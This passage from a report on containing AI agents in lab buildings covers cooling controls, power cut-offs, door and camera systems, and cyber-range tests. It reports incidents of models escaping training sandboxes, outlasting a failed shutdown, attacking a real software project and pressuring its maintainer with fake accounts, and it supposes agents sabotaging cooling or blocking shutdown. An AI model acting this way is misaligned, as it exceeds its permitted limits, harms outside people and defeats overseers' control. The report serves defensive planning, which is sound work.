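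The measures for people carry over much less well. Interviews with former employers and double doors don't apply to an AI agent. The rule that two people must approve sensitive operations could fail if a lab let two copies of the same model approve each other's requests, because whatever led one copy to make a bad request would probably lead the other to accept it. The draft prevents this for operations on the weights by requiring one of the lab's most thoroughly vetted employees to take part. Each lab decides whether other commands, which could include those to the chillers, need a second approval.

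Labs also have to choose how much of the intelligence agencies' building code to follow. According to the draft, the choice depends on whether a lab wants to guard only against theft of its weights and keys or also against sabotage and "autonomy threats". A lab that planned only for theft might later find its building poorly suited to containing its own agents.

### AI that already runs cooling plant

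AI has controlled cooling equipment for years, although the systems with the best public record are much narrower than a research agent. In 2016, Google started with a system from its subsidiary DeepMind that only recommended settings for operators to enter. In August 2018, the two companies announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a newer version was directly controlling the cooling at several Google data centres.

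This system took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use, and the system chose the combination that should use the least energy within safety limits. It then sent its choice from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it again before carrying it out.

For example, the AI might propose letting the chilled water warm to 20°C at a site where the local limit is 18°C (both numbers are invented). The local system would reject the proposal, however much energy the AI predicted it would save. The second check is valuable because it works even if the AI is wrong or someone has tampered with it.

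Google described several other limits. The system discarded actions if it was not confident of their effects. If it broke a safety limit, control passed smoothly to ordinary rules, and operators could take over at any time. The engineers also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller energy savings in return for reliability. Savings still rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. These details come from the companies themselves, which appear not to have published a test of how the limits would hold up against a system trying to get around them.

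Others have since built similar controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported that an AI controller cut energy use by about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. Meta said in 2024 that a comparable system had cut the energy used by supply fans by 20% in a pilot region, and water use by 4%. Phaidra, co-founded by one of the engineers behind Google's system, sells data centres AI that controls their cooling plant.

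*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experimental AI agent that defends industrial equipment. The agent, which learned from 14 days of network traffic, reads six counts of data packets and decides whether to reboot a live industrial process to remove an intruder. Such an agent could respond faster than a technician, but each false alarm would interrupt the process it is supposed to protect. An attacker who learned how to cause false alarms could use the agent to sabotage the process.

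Most of these systems are easy to limit because they can do so little. Google's controller chose values for a fixed list of settings, and an engineer could write down a safe range for each one. A general agent that can run code, send messages and log in to other machines is not confined to such a list. Google's record is therefore good evidence that AI can run chillers safely within a strict interface, but weak evidence about what would happen if a lab gave a research agent an operator's password.

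### What CISA and its partners advise

In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise owners to understand the risks of AI first, then ask whether a particular job needs it, since older, simpler automation may work as well. They also advise setting clear rules for who is accountable, and building in human oversight and a way for the system to fail safely.

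The agencies' advice on network design matters most for containment. An AI system often needs readings from the equipment, but it may not need a connection into the equipment's network. They prefer that the OT network send selected data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent way in. A one-way gateway would enforce this in hardware. An agent could then study the chillers' temperatures and suggest better settings, but a person would have to enter them.

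The agencies are especially cautious about large language models, the type of AI behind most general agents, and write that these models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills needed to run the equipment by hand. The technicians who manually restarted Microsoft's chillers in Sydney would probably have been slower if software had done that job for the previous five years.

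This guidance is not legally binding, and it is meant more for water plants and power stations than for AI labs. It mainly covers AI that makes mistakes or that outsiders manipulate. Most of the advice would work just as well against a misaligned agent, because an agent without a connection to the controls can't misuse them for any reason.

### How well models attack industrial networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in several steps. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

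In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed. The Decoder reported that both models got stuck on the ordinary IT systems that came before the controls, so their failures show little about how well either could handle the controls.

After the earlier failures, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* This appears to be the latest published score for that range. The important result is that the success rate is no longer zero, though ten attempts are too few to estimate it precisely. If the attempts were independent, 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

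AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no industrial equipment, but it resembles an AI lab more closely. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. An American security company helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI did not plant a way in. The models started with a network connection but no login for the company's systems, and had to take control of the Windows machines in the research network.

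AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, so the five hours in the headline presumably refer to the fastest run.

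| Test | What it simulates | Best published result | Defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a company network | 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | No active defenders |
| Cooling Tower | 7-step attack on an industrial control system | 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | No active defenders |
| Zero Energy | Research company with strong security | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Automatic protection; no security staff |

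*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats about Zero Energy. Nobody was watching for the attack or responding to it. One of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons, the software lacked recent updates, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no real users. A well-run lab with staff on watch should be harder to attack, though AISI also thinks bigger budgets or human help could improve the models' results.

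AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't measure what a member of the public could do with them. This is less reassuring for a lab, which may run its own research models without all the safeguards it applies to customers. An agent inside a lab may also already have a login, which the models in Zero Energy didn't have.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested models on physical industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models achieved every objective in eight scenarios and adapted when blocked. In one case, they got from a compromised machine at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services and so benefits from alarming results, but these fit the direction of AISI's scores. They also suggest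 that unfamiliar equipment is not much of an obstacle, so the variety of controllers in old buildings may offer little protection.

Jones (2026) reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that researchers running a different kind of test found Claude could help human hackers plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone using AI to break into a real plant's controls. The Lviv attackers broke into such controls in 2024 with simple malware, so attackers may not need AI where the controls are so poorly protected.

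These scores will go out of date much faster than a building. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that continued for the two years it might take to plan and build a data centre, the tasks would become

2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34 times

as long. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, but the newest models at the time of its May article were well above it. A lab that designs a building around what today's agents can't do will probably have the wrong building by the time it opens.

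### What went wrong in 2026

On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access, the second such escape in three months. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

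That adds up to as much as 165 minutes, about ten times as long as Booz Allen's models needed to reach an industrial control network. The two networks had little in common, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why an automatic shutdown has to work the first time.

In October, OpenAI said it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the new arrangements. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central system can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

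The 35 seconds start when someone or something gives the order to stop, not when the model gets out. If detection took 15 minutes again, it would account for 96% of a total response time of 15 minutes and 35 seconds. OpenAI has greatly shortened the stop, which failed in September, so faster detection would now help more than an even faster stop. OpenAI says its strongest models continually test the containment. This should find some gaps before a model in training does, though the testing models presumably miss some too.

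The incident at AISI in July was different because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access for a hacking test, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people and systems outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

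AISI paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designs them. AISI had resumed most testing by 1 October.

AISI later replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less. A lab therefore can't rely on an instruction such as "do not touch the building controls" to contain an agent, even if the agent can explain why it should obey.

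In both incidents, agents reached things on the internet, and neither incident is reported to have involved doors, cameras, power or cooling. The incidents are evidence that agents can go beyond their limits and that a software shutdown can fail, but not that an agent would target a building's systems.

### Power, doors and camera records

If an agent did go beyond its limits, staff would need to cut the power to stop it, get through the doors to reach the machines, and check the camera records to find out what had happened. None of these systems should therefore depend on a network that the agent can reach. This recommendation mostly extends ordinary OT practice, since no lab has published a test of it.

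Cutting power is the last resort when a software shutdown fails, as it did at OpenAI. A lab could isolate its power cut-off the way NIST describes for refineries' emergency shutdown systems, with a hand-operated switch wired directly to the breakers. The switch has to cut the supply between the batteries and the racks, because backup power would keep an agent running if staff cut only the mains.

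Staff would be reluctant to use such a switch because a false alarm is expensive. In the earlier example of a cluster with 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, stopping a training run for just one hour would cost

100,000 × (1 hour idle + 0.5 hours of lost work) × $2 = $300,000,

and restoring a hall after a sudden power cut can take much longer than an hour. It therefore makes sense to try the software shutdown first and to decide beforehand how long staff should wait before they cut the power. The switch is also a target for saboteurs, so it needs a guarded room. And it stops only the copies of an agent in that hall.

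Door controllers need similar separation. An agent on the same network as controllers like the ones Tomaschik tested at Google could keep technicians away from the servers. Google's remedy, segmentation, would work against an agent too. Staff should also have a way in that doesn't use the network, such as a mechanical key. Under NIST's rule that security must not impair safety, people must be able to get out during a fire whatever the door system is doing.

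Camera and door records are useful after an incident only if the agent can't alter them, and the logs at Google and Verkada had gaps even without tampering. A lab could send its records through a one-way gateway to storage on a separate network. Someone who took control of the cameras could still send false footage from then on, but couldn't delete records already stored. Agents that help investigate an incident could work from a copy.

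If a lab wants an agent to run the cooling, Google's 2018 design is a better model than giving the agent an operator's account. The agent would propose settings through a narrow interface, and a local controller that it can't reprogram would reject anything outside fixed limits. The agent should also have its own identity, as each of Agility Robotics' robots does, so that the lab can withdraw the agent's access without locking out the engineers. An agent that schedules repairs needs particular care because it can influence the building without sending commands to the equipment. For example, it could add a visitor to the list at the front desk.

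These measures are inconvenient. Separate networks require more equipment and more site visits, and an AI that can't reach the chillers can't respond when one fails at night. The inconvenience is small for a lab whose agents do only research, since those agents don't need to contact the chillers.

### Does an agent need the building?

An obvious objection is that an agent trying to copy itself out or contact someone outside would succeed far sooner through a gap in the internet filters or a stolen password than through a chiller. The evidence from 2026 supports this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to incidents at AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which AI systems carried out hacking that nobody had asked for during security tests. Some attacked real software suppliers. In AISI's own simulations, GPT-6 Astra did such things more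 often than two earlier OpenAI models. Another AI played the outside world in these simulations and some safeguards were off, so they measure what the model attempts, not what it could achieve.

The objection is right about escape. A lab with a limited budget should spend it first on internet access, passwords and monitoring, where agents have already exceeded their limits. None of the thieves in the cases compared earlier is known to have got in through the cooling controls, and there is no reason to think an agent would find it easier to get out that way.

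The objection assumes that the easier routes stay open, but OpenAI has already taken its frontier training offline, and the SL5 draft would put a lab's whole development network behind an air gap. Once a lab has closed the ordinary routes, a forgotten connection to the building's network matters much more. The labs that have done the most to contain their agents therefore have the strongest reason to check their buildings for such connections.

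The objection also doesn't apply to sabotage or to resisting a shutdown, because neither requires a way out. An agent that could change the cooling settings could stop a hall full of servers, including those that run the monitoring. An agent that could control the power switches might prevent staff from turning it off. Nobody has observed either, and both would require an agent to go well beyond the 2026 incidents in acting against the people running it. But a model could cause much the same damage through one serious mistake with an operator's account, whatever its goals.

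Most of this protection is worth having even if an AI agent never tries to escape. A network barrier between the servers and the chillers also hinders an outsider who has taken over an employee's laptop, and a shutdown switch that no network can reach is just as useful in an ordinary electrical emergency. A lab that is about to sign a lease can ask for both at little extra cost. A lab in an existing building could start by checking whether the machines that run its agents can reach the landlord's controls.
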